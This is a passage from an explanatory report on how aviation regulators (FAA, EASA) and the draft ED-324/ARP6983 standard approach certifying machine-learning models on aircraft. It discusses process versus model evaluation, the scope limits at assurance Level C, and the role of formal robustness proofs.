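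The FAA has used the same list to criticise ED-324, the industry's draft standard for machine learning, arguing that it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that ends up on the aircraft. The objection is reasonable because a careful team can follow the whole process and still produce a network that fails, for example, at noon, and only an examination of the finished network would reveal this. A proof about the deployed weights is the kind of evidence the FAA is asking for.

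Evaluating the finished model is not enough. A test set without shadows will miss a problem with shadows however thoroughly engineers evaluate the network, and nobody can judge the test set without knowing how the team chose it. The FAA recognises this by including data completeness in its list. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the fixed model that runs on the aircraft. The two authorities therefore differ less about the evidence than about which part of it a standard should emphasise.

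### ED-324 and its limits

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE has worked since 2019 on a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, so that a manufacturer can satisfy the European and American authorities with one set of evidence.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in operation. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns a level above C. It also excludes information security and human factors. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

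The standard adds a layer between the rules for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. In this layer, engineers treat one or more models and the processing of their data as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. They verify its data and trained model, then implement it under existing standards such as DO-178C. They must also check that the model performs as well on the aircraft as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can do this last check only once the model is part of the larger system.

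In 2023, Cofer outlined an earlier draft that required verification of the trained model to show generalisation, stability and robustness. A robustness proof around sample inputs addresses stability directly. The committee's 2025 presentation does not mention formal methods, and neither outline requires them. An applicant would probably have to agree with the authority on how much a proof counts as evidence.

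The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. Publication has not been confirmed. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention the standard, although it mainly lists EASA's own documents. EASA had worried that ED-324 might come too late for its rulemaking. Applicants should treat the details of the draft as provisional until they have the final text.

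The limit at Level C means that applicants can get little certification credit for formal evidence. Authorities require hardly anything at Level D that a proof could replace, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for machine learning at Levels A and B, where a proof would be most valuable.

Cofer proposed a different boundary in 2023. He would allow networks up to Level A if they have a small number of well-defined numerical inputs and the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. The justification could come from formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He would still exclude camera networks from the higher levels.

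This boundary has a better technical basis than one based on assurance level alone, because once engineers have bounded a network's output for every input, the network is far more like conventional software than like TaxiNet. The argument for the committee's caution is that nobody has yet operated certified networks long enough to know how often such a justification turns out to be wrong, and at Level A a single mistake could destroy an aircraft. Operating small, thoroughly analysed networks at Levels C and D would provide some of the missing experience, if developers record how often a proved property fails in service.
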